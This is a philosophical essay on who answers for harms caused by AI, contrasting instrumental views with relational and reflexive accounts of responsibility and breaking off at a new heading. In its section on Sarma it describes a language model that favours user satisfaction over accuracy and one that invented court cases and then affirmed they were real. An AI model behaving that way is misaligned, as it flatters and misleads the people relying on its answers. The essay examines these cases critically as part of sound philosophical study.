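# Relational and reflexive responsibility for AI, and the case against treating AI as a neutral tool

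## What it means to be responsible for a technology

Responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer for what an AI system does, to whom, and on what grounds. Discussions usually start from the instrumental theory of technology, which holds that technologies are means to human ends, so only people answer for what they do with them. On this view, when an AI system causes harm, the task is to find the person who controlled it and knew what they were doing. Critics reply that responsibility is relational, meaning that it holds between an agent and those the agent must answer to, and that a search for the controlling agent covers only one side of that relation. They also call it reflexive, because agents can take on responsibility themselves and can question the assumptions and arrangements people use to assign it.

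"Responsible", "instrumental" and "reflexive" all have several meanings in this debate, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different things.

### The parts of the relation

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, mentions a person who is denied a loan only because he lives in a particular neighbourhood. If a bank's scoring software produced the refusal, saying that the bank is responsible would leave most of the claim unstated. Stahl, in *Accountability and Reflective Responsibility in Information Systems*, defines responsibility as the ascription of an object (what someone is responsible for) to a subject (whoever is responsible). An ascription also needs a norm for judging the object and an authority that applies the norm and attaches rewards or penalties. The norm and the authority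 are easy to find in law but not in morality because, as Stahl points out, people share no single morality and no institution enforces one.

Coeckelbergh adds the addressee, the person to whom the subject owes an answer, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". The addressee and the authority can be different people. If the refused applicant sues, the court is the authority, but the bank owes its reasons to the applicant. Coeckelbergh thinks that standard accounts of responsibility for technology tend to neglect the addressee. He allows that people can be responsible to animals too, though only humans can ask for and understand an explanation, if necessary on behalf of someone who cannot.

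| Part | Question | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is responsible? | The bank, a loan officer or the software's developer |
| Object | For what? | This refusal, or the pattern of refusals across the neighbourhood |
| Addressee | To whom? | The applicant |
| Norm | By what standard? | A law against discrimination, or a moral idea of fairness |
| Authority | Who judges and enforces? | A court or regulator; for a moral charge, perhaps only public opinion |
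| Time | Looking back or ahead? | Fault for the refusal, or a duty to repair the software |
| Mode | Who does the ascribing? | The regulator blames the bank, or the bank accepts the blame |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises the computer ethicist Gotterbarn's complaint that computing professionals think of responsibility as finding someone to blame after something has gone wrong, which encourages everyone to look for excuses. He wants them to adopt a "positive" responsibility instead, a standing duty to consider what their work may do to others. A developer can have that duty before any harm occurs, and can keep it even if nobody ever finds fault with the result.

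### Control and knowledge

Not everyone connected with an outcome is responsible for it. The traditional tests of responsibility go back to Aristotle, who observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people praise and blame voluntary actions but pardon, or even pity, involuntary ones. An action is involuntary if it happens under compulsion or through ignorance. A compelled action starts outside the agent, who contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries someone off. Pressure alone usually doesn't make an action involuntary. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm would never do so for its own sake, but Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary because the sailor chooses it and the movement begins in him. A developer who releases a system early because a manager insists is more like the sailor than the man carried off by the wind, although Aristotle grants pardon when the pressure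 is more than human nature can bear.

Later philosophers turned these two excuses into two requirements for responsibility. The agent must have controlled the act (the control condition) and known what he or she was doing (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing divides these into three conditions (a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose), while Stahl counts five, listing power and personal qualities such as self-control separately.

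Aristotle thinks ignorance of the particular circumstances can excuse an act, provided the agent regrets it afterwards. He does not excuse ignorance of what one ought to do, and says people blame a person for it. So he could excuse a developer who did not know that neighbourhood was a proxy for race in the bank's data, if the developer later regretted what he had done, but not one who saw nothing wrong with refusing people because of their race.

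Aristotle's particulars include what one is doing, whom one is acting on and what instrument one is using. One of his examples is a man who fired a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Coeckelbergh remarks that philosophers often overlook the instrument, although it is the particular most relevant to technology. A judge who relies on a machine-learning system's estimate that a prisoner will reoffend, without knowing how the system reached it, does not fully know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh adds that Aristotle's list omits "with whom" one is acting. Many people work on an AI system, often years apart, and few of them know what the others did.

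Ignorance also does not excuse people who brought it on themselves. Aristotle notes that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who had the power to stay sober, and punished ignorance that came from carelessness. But what counts as careless changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing retells Friedman's case of a programmer who released a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, as an experiment. It spread much faster than he expected, and he lost control of it. Worms were new at the time, and Friedman asked whether the programmer had been negligent. The same excuse would be weak today. Philosophers still dispute whether an AI system can cause harm while no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility, a case known as a responsibility gap. FAU's April 2026 workshop, *Beyond Responsibility*, took this problem as its starting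 point.

### Attributing an act, answering for it and paying for it

A person can cause something without being morally responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion, but he may not be to blame if he had no reason to expect it. Being morally responsible can also mean more than one thing.

The philosopher Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it comes from that person's own values and so reveals something about them. Holding the person accountable also involves making demands of them and responding adversely when they fail to meet those demands. Because this response can hurt, it raises questions of fairness that attribution does not, such as whether it is fair to respond this way to an offender whose squalid upbringing made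 it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for the standards they broke. David Shoemaker later added answerability, which concerns the judgements behind an act.

Suppose the bank's head of lending decided that the software should take neighbourhood into account. The decision is hers, and it shows what she was willing to accept in return for fewer bad loans. The applicant can ask her why she made it, and she may have good reasons, bad ones or none. Answerability in this sense is the duty and ability to give reasons to those entitled to ask. Whether the bank should dismiss her, or a regulator should fine the bank, is a separate question of accountability, which involves a forum, a body that can question the actor, judge its conduct and impose consequences.

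Philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame for acts they could not control. Attributionists think they do if the act reflects the person's own judgements, while critics find this unfair. Terminology also varies. Stahl reserves "accountability" for the mechanisms that let people trace an outcome to a subject, such as records of who did what, and regards these mechanisms as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

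### Three claims under the name of instrumentalism

The neutrality thesis is the claim that an artefact has no values of its own and only its use is good or bad. Gotterbarn considers it a misconception that lets programmers take too narrow a view of their job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing reports his example of a programmer who had to make an X-ray device move up or down a pole to whatever height a technician chose. The programmer solved this problem without considering that a patient might be in the way. A technician later sent the device to table height with a patient underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. A defender of neutrality can accept this account and still blame only the people involved, not the device.

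The tool-status thesis is about moral standing. It holds that machines bear no responsibility and that people owe them nothing. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The warning covers only the first half of the thesis, because it leaves open what people might owe a machine. Bryson, another author in the encyclopedia's survey, treats both halves as a matter of choice. She argues that people may well be able to build machines with the capacities for moral agency, but she sees no coherent reason to create artefacts that compete with humans for moral standing.

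Instrumentalism about responsibility treats praise and blame as instruments, justified by their effects, such as better conduct later. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward to produce the intended effects. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar account in 1961. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility summarises his objection, R. Jay Wallace argues that this leaves out the attitude in blame, which is backward-looking and directed at the particular person who did wrong. Critics also point out that the view might sometimes justify blaming someone known to be innocent because doing so would have good effects. Manuel Vargas and others have tried to meet such criticisms by justifying the general practice of holding people responsible, on the ground that it helps them become better moral agents.

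Philosophers call these accounts of blame "forward-looking", which can make them sound like claims about duties for the future. The two are independent, since someone can think that developers have a duty to prevent harm and also that blame is fitting only as a response to what a person has done. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly every theorist of the knowledge condition takes this backward-looking view of blame.

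A person can hold any one of the three claims without the other two. Suppose three colleagues at the bank disagree about the refused loan. Anna accepts only the neutrality thesis. She thinks the software is neutral and only the bank's use of it was wrong. But she also thinks a machine might one day have feelings, and that people would then owe it decent treatment. She thinks the head of lending deserves blame, whether or not it does any good. Ben accepts only the tool-status thesis. He thinks the software favours some neighbourhoods by design, and he is certain that no machine will ever answer for anything or have a claim on anyone. Like Anna, he thinks blame depends on what people deserve. Carla accepts only instrumentalism about responsibility. She agrees with Ben about the design, but she thinks the point of blame is to improve next year's lending, and she would call the software responsible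 if penalties could change its behaviour.

Published positions divide along similar lines. Johnson, also in the survey of computing, denies that computers are moral agents but holds that people inscribe their values and intentions in them. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible, but grants that technology shapes what people do more than a mere instrument would. Stahl judges an ascription of responsibility by whether it improves life for those involved, and for particular purposes he is willing to count collective bodies and even information-processing machines as subjects of responsibility. The instrumental theory of technology often combines the claim that technology is neutral with the claim that it is a tool, so an argument against one claim may not refute the other.

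### Three senses of "reflexive"

In one sense, "reflexive" describes who ascribes responsibility. Stahl lists transitive, reflexive and vicarious ascriptions. An ascription is transitive if a regulator holds a bank responsible, reflexive if the bank holds itself responsible, and vicarious if one party answers for another, as an employer may for an employee. Reflexive ascription need not involve much reflection, since a developer can say "that was my fault" and go on working exactly as before.

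Being reflexive can also mean examining one's own assumptions and position. Coeckelbergh observes that developers may not know their own biases, notice that these enter an algorithm, or realise that their work has moral significance. A reflexive developer at the bank would ask why neighbourhood had seemed a natural measure of risk, and whether it would have seemed so to someone who lived there. This reflexivity bears on the knowledge condition because it is one way of finding out what one is doing.

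The word can also mean answering for how people share out responsibility. Stahl calls this "reflective responsibility", which is easy to confuse with his reflexive ascription. *Reflective Responsibility* (Stahl, 2004) introduces the idea of applying responsibility to itself by asking whether a given way of assigning responsibility is itself responsible. In his later paper, Stahl discusses a company that installs a large software system to run its operations. The chief executive has the power to decide but cannot assess the results in detail. The staff who enter the data understand their own part of the system but have no power to change it. Stahl wants everyone affected by the system to discuss who should answer for what, under which rules and before which authority, instead of simply blaming someone based on their position in the organisation chart. A related term, meta-responsibility, means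 responsibility for whether the whole network of responsibilities around a system works.

A company can be reflexive in some of these senses and not in others. It might publicly accept blame for its loan software and train its developers to look for their own biases, but still write contracts that make its customers liable for every future claim.

The critique that treats responsibility as both relational and reflexive draws on moral philosophy, philosophy of technology, feminist and African ethics, critical theory and responsible innovation rather than on a single school, and its arguments do not all share the same premises. Coeckelbergh starts from Aristotle and holds that only humans can be responsible. Stahl focuses on consequences, and takes from the critical theorist Jürgen Habermas the ideal of a discussion in which everyone affected can speak. Buddeberg (2026), writing on shared responsibility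 for AI, draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young and on the idea of structural injustice. One can agree with Coeckelbergh that the bank owes the applicant its reasons and still reject Stahl's view that the purpose of holding people responsible is to improve social life.

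## The instrumentalist case that AI is a tool and people answer for it

The view that these critics oppose starts from a definition of technology. Heidegger wrote in *The Question Concerning Technology* that everyone knows two answers to what technology is: a means to an end and a human activity. He thought the two belong together because people set ends and find the means to reach them. This definition covers a jet airliner as well as a hand tool.

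The philosopher Andrew Feenberg called this the most widely accepted view of technology. On this view, tools serve their users' purposes and have no values of their own. Efficiency is then the only standard for judging a device, as Lyotard described. One technical "move" is better than another if it achieves more or uses less energy, regardless of truth, justice or beauty. By that standard, the bank's loan software is good if it predicts defaults more accurately or more cheaply than loan officers do. Whether it is fair to refuse people because of where they live is a question about the bank.

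None of the three was defending the theory, but their descriptions help explain its appeal. The theory works for corkscrews, garden hoses and telephones, and when a device does harm, it directs attention to the people who designed, made or used it. The law already has categories for these cases, such as product liability for a defective design and malpractice for a professional who misuses equipment.

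### A category mistake and an excuse

Defenders of the theory argue that people who hold a machine responsible misunderstand what kind of thing it is, and that doing so gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility.

Ada Lovelace gave an old version of the first reason. She wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. One reply is that a machine that learns does things nobody ordered. Johnson's (2006) argument in *Computer systems* does not depend on Lovelace's claim. She takes five conditions from action theory, the philosophical study of what makes behaviour an action. The agent must have an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". The agent must do something outwardly, and the internal state must cause it. The behaviour must have an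 effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers meet every condition except the first. A computer's signal can switch off a life-support machine, for instance. But she argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if people chose to describe them as having some, computers would still have no intending to act.

Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and see a gun within reach, but only John shoots. Johnson says the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. She thinks morality and accountability would make no sense without that freedom.

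Some computers are also unpredictable, which might seem to give them a similar freedom. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether a machine's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters, and she admits that human freedom is itself somewhat mysterious. This reply is too weak to support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if nobody can know, the question is still open. Philosophers who think people can be responsible even if prior causes fix their choices will also reject her condition, for both people and machines.

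Johnson's argument that machines depend on people is stronger. She gives the example of a landmine that explodes years after a war and kills a child. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off. Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one, and learns which techniques work best. In time neither its designer nor its user can say precisely how it does this. Johnson thinks they are no less connected to the harm, because releasing a program they do not fully understand is itself "risky behavior". This also answers developers who plead ignorance under the knowledge condition, since they knew the program was unpredictable even if they didn't know what it would do.

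The other reason not to blame machines is that people will use them to avoid blame. Helen Nissenbaum called this "the computer as scapegoat" in 1996. A bank clerk blames the computer for an error, and a student blames it for a late essay. The excuse is often reasonable but incomplete. Once people have one explanation, they tend to stop looking for others, and nobody asks who wrote the software or who decided to rely on it. Johnson adds that people who come to see computers as acting independently may also come to believe that technology develops by its own logic, and stop trying to influence its direction.

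The scapegoat argument would still apply if machines were moral agents, because a company could blame a machine to avoid responsibility whether or not the machine was guilty. But the argument is a prediction about how people behave, and it holds only if blaming a machine leaves less blame for everyone else. This isn't necessarily true, since a court can convict a director even though the law treats the company as a person. How well a machine works as an excuse depends on whether the institutions that investigate a harm keep investigating after they trace it to the machine.

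### Robots as products

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that having servants is useful provided nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let owners think their robots are persons. Bryson defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. In a later blog post, *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed humans cannot be slaves and had used the word to stress that robots are not human. She thinks it would be unethical to own the modified human clones of *Blade Runner*.

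Bryson assigns fault for robots as people ordinarily do for tools. If a tool causes damage, the operator is usually at fault, but the operator can sue the manufacturer if the tool malfunctioned because it was badly made. She sees no reason to treat an autonomous gun differently from a dishwasher in this respect. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, on a few "bad apples" among the privates. Some of the privates may have been culpable, but she places ultimate responsibility with the chain of command that created the conditions they worked in.

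Bryson also describes an unstaffed railway station. Its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could, but when a train fails to stop as scheduled at six on a Sunday morning, there is nobody to apologise or to find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The company has saved a salary and reduced its responsibility for service from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do. Bryson defends the view that machines are tools, but her complaint is partly that the passenger has nobody to turn to. A critic who thinks of responsibility as relational could make the same complaint.

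Bryson says builders should mass-produce robot bodies and continually back up each robot's memory elsewhere, so that nobody ever hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. They should also avoid making robots look human, and should let owners see the program underneath the friendly interface. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that the moral standing of machines is a matter of choice because societies construct both their machines and their ethical systems. She concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations.

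A similar position appears in the Principles of Robotics, which Bryson helped write in 2011 for the EPSRC, a British research council. Slides from the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, an international AI conference, list five principles, including that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents" and that every robot should have a person with legal responsibility for it, which the slides compare to the title document of a car. A register of these people would show whom to approach first after an accident, but not whether that person was morally at fault.

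Bryson's argument works best as advice to builders who have not yet built anything. If somebody ignored it and made a machine that could suffer, the builder would have done wrong by Bryson's standard, but the machine would still suffer, and the builder's wrongdoing would not justify treating it as a thing.

### Strict with developers or easy on them

Johnson and Bryson both hold the tool-status thesis. Fewer philosophers explicitly defend the neutrality thesis, though many people take it for granted. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which someone can use either to build a house or to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry has written that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

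Pitt (2014) gives the fullest defence in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement motivates action. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reconstructs his argument as follows: an artefact could embody moral values only if people could identify those values empirically from the artefact, and people cannot do this, so artefacts cannot embody moral values.

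Pitt's argument depends largely on his definition of a value as an act of endorsing. Under that definition, no hammer or algorithm could contain a value, whatever anybody found out about it. Heyndels objects that a value such as fairness is the thing people endorse, not their endorsement of it. Heyndels also denies that values are impossible to identify, because historians and social scientists can find out what an artefact is for and what it does. Because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, a single artefact that does so would refute him.

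The neutrality thesis appeals to people who make things. An article from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes that it seems to absolve inventors and engineers of the bad effects of their creations and to favour open innovation, in which users determine the consequences. *On Guns and other Devices* illustrates the common view with the American National Rifle Association's slogan that people kill people and guns do not, which likewise draws attention to the shooter. Heyndels warns that developers can use the thesis to evade responsibility.

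The neutrality thesis does not by itself absolve developers. Someone who sells a knife to a customer who has just announced a plan to commit murder is at fault even if the knife is neutral. But someone who believes that only the use of a device can be wrong has little reason to examine its design. In the case of the X-ray machine that crushed a patient, such a person would probably start with the technician who sent the machine down to table height. Johnson, who calls computers "far from neutral", would start with both the technician and the programmer. She wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. Heyndels agrees that the values in an artefact come from what people intended or culpably failed to notice, and that its creators should answer for them.

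A person can deny that machines are responsible for anything and still demand a lot of the people who build them. One drawback is that developers who had to answer for every unexpected result of a system that learns might release fewer such systems. But drug companies and carmakers already have to test their products before selling them, and the same caution might be just as welcome in AI.

### Whether an optimising system can follow a norm

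Johnson argued from freedom and Bryson from ownership. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues from how language models work. The usual way to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Sarma argues that the result can never be responsible for anything, in four steps:

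1. Only a system that norms can govern is able to bear responsibility, and a system either has this capacity or lacks it.
2. To have it, a system must treat some boundaries as beyond trading, and must stop when one is under threat even if continuing would score higher.
3. Maximising an objective determines everything an RLHF-trained model does, so it trades every value against every other and always continues to the best-scoring output.
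4. Such a model therefore bears no responsibility, and people bear all of it.

Sarma says that if such a system scored 100 points for factual accuracy and 101 for user satisfaction, it would produce the satisfying answer over the accurate one. Sarma's main example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. According to Sarma, the system was optimising correctly, and the lawyers' mistake was to treat its output as testimony.

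The requirement about stopping rests on a regress argument. A system that checks itself by reasoning relies on the same reasoning that may have failed, so the check needs its own check, and so on. Sarma concludes that something must interrupt the reasoning directly, much as pain makes a person pull a hand off a hot stove before thinking about it.

Sarma holds designers responsible for choosing an architecture with these failings, deployers for presenting the system as an authority and for the pressure they put on staff, and operators for checking what it produces. But Sarma expects employers to respond to faster machines by giving staff less time per check, until checking becomes a formality. Operators then lose much of the control that responsibility requires, so more of the blame should fall on the deployer who set the quotas.

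A critic could deny any of the four steps. Functionalists, who care more about what a system does than what it is made of, would say that a machine that kept to norms as reliably as a good professional would be following them. Sarma replies that the resemblance breaks down in new situations and under hostile pressure. But this reply describes how present systems behave, so it cannot support a conclusion that Sarma means to hold at any level of capability. Utilitarians would reject the idea that a moral agent needs boundaries that cannot be traded off against other goods, since they think a good person weighs everything on a single scale.

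The claim that maximisation determines everything a model does is the easiest to doubt. Training maximises a score, but a finished model answering a question normally calculates which word is likely to come next, not that score. Sarma makes the same distinction in defence of human beings, arguing that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness but produced minds that work by their own logic and do not pursue fitness at every step. A critic can ask why the same could not be true of a trained network. Sarma would still be right that many models give in to pressure they ought to resist, but this would not prove that every optimised system must. Sarma also leaves open whether a system that combined a language model with some other component could meet the requirements.

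The last step needs a further premise, because a machine can lack responsibility without people having all of it. Those who believe in responsibility gaps mostly agree that the machine is not responsible, but they worry that the people involved also lacked control and knowledge. Sarma calls the gap a "mirage" that comes from crediting machines with partial agency, which does not address that worry. Johnson's point about the risk of releasing an unpredictable program does address it, without requiring a theory of how language models work.

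### Blame as an instrument

Johnson and Sarma ask what an agent must be like before anyone can blame it, whereas instrumentalists about responsibility, such as Schlick and Smart, start with what blame achieves. Smart's example was a schoolboy, Tommy, who has not done his homework. A threat may make Tommy work if he is lazy, but it is pointless if he is unable to do the homework. Schlick and Smart care about whether blame can change what a person does, so they don't need the mysterious freedom that Johnson requires.

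This account gives a good reason to blame the bank's developers for the refused loans, even if they could not have predicted the refusals, because blame may persuade them to test the next version on applicants from different neighbourhoods. But the objection about blaming the innocent still applies if blaming an uninvolved software company would improve the whole industry.

Vargas tries to keep the benefits without this result. According to *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame* (Cabantangan, 2024), he preserves the backward-looking norms that ordinarily guide praise and blame, but argues that their effects justify having them. He calls these norms, and the practices, attitudes and judgements that go with them, the "responsibility system", as McCormick reports in *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*. A referee awards a penalty only because a player committed a foul, but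 the league keeps the rule because it makes the game safer. Similarly, a regulator should blame the bank's head of lending only for what she did, but society has a regulator because lending is fairer with one.

McGeer argues that people stay sensitive to moral reasons partly because others hold them to account. *Working out how Blame works* (2026) also credits her with the idea that blame signals a commitment to moral norms. The paper warns that explaining what blame does need not show blame in a good light. It rejects Matthieu Queloz's argument that such an explanation must diverge from a justification by consequences, and that blame needs some other kind of justification. A related practical difficulty is that a developer who can tell that a manager is expressing outrage purely to improve next quarter's testing may not take the outrage seriously. P. F. Strawson had raised an objection similar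 to Wallace's against accounts like Schlick's.

Instrumentalism also poses a problem for those who think machines are only tools. Reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, so if being responsible only meant responding to rewards and penalties, a language model would seem to qualify. It is harder for a model to qualify under McGeer's version, which requires sensitivity to moral reasons as well as behaviour that penalties can adjust. Someone who wants to combine instrumentalism with the view that machines are only tools therefore has reason to prefer her version to Schlick's.

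Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that forward-looking views of this kind hold promise for AI. Many philosophers think AI threatens responsibility because nobody fully understands or controls what the systems do. Vallor and Vierkant reply that cognitive science has found much the same about human beings, who often do not know why they act and have less control over their behaviour than they suppose. Instrumentalists had already responded to this by revising the idea of responsibility, asking how holding people responsible can make them better agents in future. Holding a developer responsible for a system they did not fully understand can still make them more careful with the next one. Vallor and Vierkant see a different problem, an imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect, which the Centre for Technomoral Futures is now investigating in *The Vulnerability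 Gap*. Improving developers' future conduct would not by itself remove that imbalance.

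## The relational case that responsibility is owed to someone

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) agreed with the instrumentalists that blame has useful effects, but thought that describing only those effects left out what blame is. He was trying to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that prior causes fix everything people do, though he admitted he did not know exactly what the thesis was. The pessimists, as he called them, held that nobody really deserves blame if determinism is true. The optimists, whose view resembles Schlick's, replied that blame and punishment regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways whether or not determinism is true, and that this is enough to justify them.

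Strawson looked for the missing part in ordinary dealings between people. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way that she does not resent the accident. Philosophers now use Strawson's term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. People have these attitudes in response to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show them, and the attitudes rest on a demand that others show at least some regard.

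The woman might stop resenting the man if she learns that somebody pushed him, or that he did not see her hand. Excuses like these show that he did not lack regard for her, and she still expects it from him. If she learns instead that he is severely deranged, she is likely to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson thought one could negotiate with such a person but only pretend to reason or quarrel with him.

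Strawson told the pessimists that nobody adopts the objective attitude out of a belief in determinism. People adopt it because the other person is incapable of ordinary relationships, or sometimes because they want a rest from the strain of involvement. He doubted that any theory could make people adopt it towards everyone permanently, since they would have to give up personal relationships as they know them. He objected that the optimists described blame as if everyone who blames takes the objective attitude, when someone who is indignant at an offender withdraws some goodwill but still sees the offender as a member of the moral community. He concluded that practices of blame "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them".

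Suppose the bank responds to the refused loans by quietly moving its head of lending to a job where she can do no more harm. This may work, but nobody has told her that she wronged anyone. In Strawson's terms, the bank has managed her without blaming her. People can only manage the loan software. Engineers can retrain it, but it would be odd to resent it.

Bystanders and wrongdoers have reactive attitudes too. Strawson described indignation as resentment on behalf of someone else, and linked guilt to the demands people make on themselves. He thought these attitudes were connected, and that someone who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignant for others would be a kind of "moral solipsist". So the applicant's resentment, his neighbours' indignation and the head of lending's guilt can all respond to the same lack of regard. But a demand for regard does not by itself create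 a duty to explain oneself, and writers who apply relational ideas to AI disagree about what else is needed.

### The instrumentalist's reply

In *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, Jefferson (2019) accepts much of Strawson's description but remains an instrumentalist. She thinks Smart was wrong to consider only behaviour, because this makes it hard to distinguish holding a person responsible from training a dog. Like Vargas, she argues that the practice of blame as a whole is justified because it helps people develop moral agency, meaning sensitivity to moral reasons and willingness to act on them. Unlike Vargas, she defines responsible agents as those whose moral agency other people can develop or sustain through praise and blame. On this definition, responsibility comes in degrees, and children have some.

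In this account, resentment and guilt are useful because they make wrongdoing less attractive. People who blame with feeling may even do more good than people who focus on the results. Jefferson compares this to Peter Railton's view that a person can sometimes produce better consequences by not aiming at them, and grants that whether this is true of blame is an empirical question. She agrees with Strawson's followers that whether the head of lending showed ill will depends entirely on the head of lending's conduct, but thinks that how others should respond depends on how the response affects relationships and moral agency.

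Strawson may have been closer to this position than he sounds. He wrote that the optimist's view would be right if it were modified radically enough, and McGeer (2014) reads him as a consequentialist. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* points out that he accused the optimists only of leaving a gap. The paper fills that gap by arguing that practices of blame are justified both by how they regulate behaviour and by the relationships they make possible.

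Jefferson and Strawson would now agree about most cases. If the developer of the loan software were about to retire and nobody else would ever hear of the matter, Smart would have little reason to blame him. Jefferson could still call him blameworthy because the general practice is worth having, and Strawson could do so because the applicant has something to resent. They would disagree if somebody proposed changing the practice. If a regulator found that developers became more conscientious when they never had to face the people they had harmed, Jefferson would have to weigh this gain against the damage to relationships, and might favour the change. A relational theorist would object that the applicants had lost something that belonged to them. Jefferson can explain why blame concerns past conduct and involves feeling, but she gives the applicant no claim that would still hold if honouring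 it stopped being useful.

### Answers and explanations

Engineers and regulators often want AI systems to be "explainable", usually because they think people who use a system should know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh adds that people affected by a decision can demand reasons for it, and he thinks this may be the main reason to require explainability. A loan officer who uses an AI system and cannot explain a refusal therefore fails the applicant too, because she cannot give him the reasons he can demand.

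A person therefore has to do the explaining. Coeckelbergh thinks techniques that reveal how a model reached its output matter because they help someone answer. People rarely give one another a complete causal history. They pick out what the other person wants to know, and he sees no reason to ask more of developers. The system only has to be transparent enough to support that kind of explanation, which makes the technical task easier in one respect. But its developers and users also have to imagine what the people it affects might ask, and he suggests that they find out. He would also consider a legal right to an explanation, since he read European data protection law as giving people only a right to information, such as the fact that AI was in use.

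Automated missile defence and high-frequency trading systems act too fast for anyone to ask why in time, and Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation there. An explanation also may not be a reason. "The model gave your postcode a high weight" could accurately explain a bank's refusal, but the applicant wanted the bank to defend its decision and say why it thinks judging him by his postcode is fair. Coeckelbergh asks whether people need explanations or reasons, and his argument favours reasons.

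Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, adds a responsibility to make sense of events. After an air crash that kills three hundred people, investigators can establish the causes and a court can decide who was at fault, but the relatives still have to understand what has happened to their lives, which they usually do by telling a story. Coeckelbergh draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who held that a plot combines separate characters, motives and events into a meaningful whole. Societies also have to make sense of events, such as those of a colonial past. AI can contribute to these stories, but Coeckelbergh insists that humans remain responsible for them.

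People have this looser kind of responsibility mainly to themselves and their communities. Coeckelbergh describes it as something they cannot avoid doing, rather than something others may blame them for. It helps explain why a grieving family might find a technically complete accident report inadequate. It is less helpful to the refused applicant, who wants an answer from the bank and cannot get one by making sense of the refusal himself.

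### Decisions that a person should make

A bank could meet Coeckelbergh's requirements by letting software decide and having a well-briefed employee give the reasons. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that in some cases this would not be enough, even if the software always reached the same conclusions as human experts. She focuses on high-stakes decisions by people, such as judges, doctors and fellow citizens, who already have duties to the person affected. Unlike the operators of autonomous weapons, they usually have time to decide for themselves.

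Susienka's argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. She thinks a defendant sentenced to life in prison deserves a judge who appreciates what the sentence means for that particular life and endorses it as the judge's own decision. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". She thinks AI cannot do it because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, and that a judge who merely reports a system's output has not done it either. The defendant deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". The loss of such a judgment differs from a responsibility gap because it remains even when the decision is correct and everyone knows whom to hold accountable.

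Susienka also thinks handing over such decisions diminishes the people who used to make them. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has a chance to ask whether the law is right. Citizens who no longer take part in such judgements may lose what John Dewey called "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

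A sceptic could point out that human judges also generalise from past cases, and that a judge who hears forty cases in a morning takes on little of the burden of deciding each one. Susienka can answer that this judge is neglecting a duty that a machine could not have in the first place. Her answer is less clear if the machine is more accurate. A patient might sensibly give up some of a doctor's attention for a better chance of the right treatment. The patient would still lose something, as Susienka argues, but she does not show that the loss always outweighs the gain.

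### Structures with no single culprit

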